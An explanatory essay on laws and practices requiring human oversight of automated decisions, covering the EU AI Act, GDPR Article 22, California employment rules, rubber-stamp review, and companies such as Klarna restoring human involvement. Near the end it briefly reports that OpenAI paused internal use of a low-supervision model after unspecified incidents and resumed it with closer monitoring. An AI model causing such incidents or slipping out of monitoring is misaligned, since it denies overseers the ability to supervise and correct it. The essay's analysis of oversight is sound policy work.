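A company may keep a human reviewer because the law requires one. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that decide who receives public benefits or set prices for health insurance. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be aware that people tend to trust machines too much.

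The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can step in, can be enough. But for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it usually requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the EU postponed them in July, to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives companies more time to design proper oversight, but also lets them operate without it for longer.

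Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. An insurer could use one of these exceptions to settle claims automatically and keep clerks for customers who object.

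Guidance from European data protection authorities says that the person who intervenes must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token approval does not count. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in 2023 that an automatically calculated credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A bank can't avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee sign the refusal.

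California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions applies a similar principle to employment. If software can't make the decision alone, a manager must be free to keep an employee whom the software would dismiss. Under an earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, an employer that relied mainly on software to fire someone would have needed a human reviewer to examine the output and gather other evidence, such as supervisors' evaluations and the employee's personnel file.

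Shulman doubts that laws requiring a human decision would preserve much human control once AI could manage a company better than people can. Companies would have a strong financial incentive to use the AI, and they could comply by employing someone to "rubber stamp" its decisions. He points out that chief executives and politicians already sign work their subordinates have prepared. If the laws seriously reduced productivity, companies would also press for their removal.

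A rule that requires evidence from outside the AI is harder to satisfy by simply signing off, since an inspector can check whether the manager obtained the personnel file. Article 14 is harder to enforce because it concerns a person's ability to reverse a decision, which they may never use. None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Regulators could ask for the results of tests with planted errors, from which they would learn more than from an organisation chart that includes a reviewer.

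### Companies that restored human involvement

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced an AI assistant for customer service in early 2024. It announced that the assistant had handled two thirds of its customer chats in the first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers resolved their problems in less than two minutes, down from 11.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always speak to a human, while its AI assistant continued to handle most chats. This restored a form of escalation without requiring staff to approve every answer.

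Klarna had a commercial reason to correct the mistake, because dissatisfied customers can take their business elsewhere. An agency that wrongly refuses benefits has much less incentive, since the people it refuses have nowhere else to apply. Other companies bring people back because a business partner asks. Aurora, for example, put an observer in the front seat at a truck maker's request.

In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed to work on long tasks with little supervision, after incidents during that use. It later resumed with closer monitoring and access for fewer people. Limiting access reduces the number of places where the model can do damage, and monitoring lets people supervise it and step in, but neither requires a person to approve each action.

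A pause is easier when the system is internal, because no customer depends on it and the company can switch it off. If the system serves the public, the company has to find people to take over. Klarna could recruit customer-service staff within months and train them while the assistant handled most chats. An insurer that had dismissed its clerks and then found errors in a fifth of its claims would need experienced replacements immediately, and might have to compete for them with rivals that had dropped the check at the same time.
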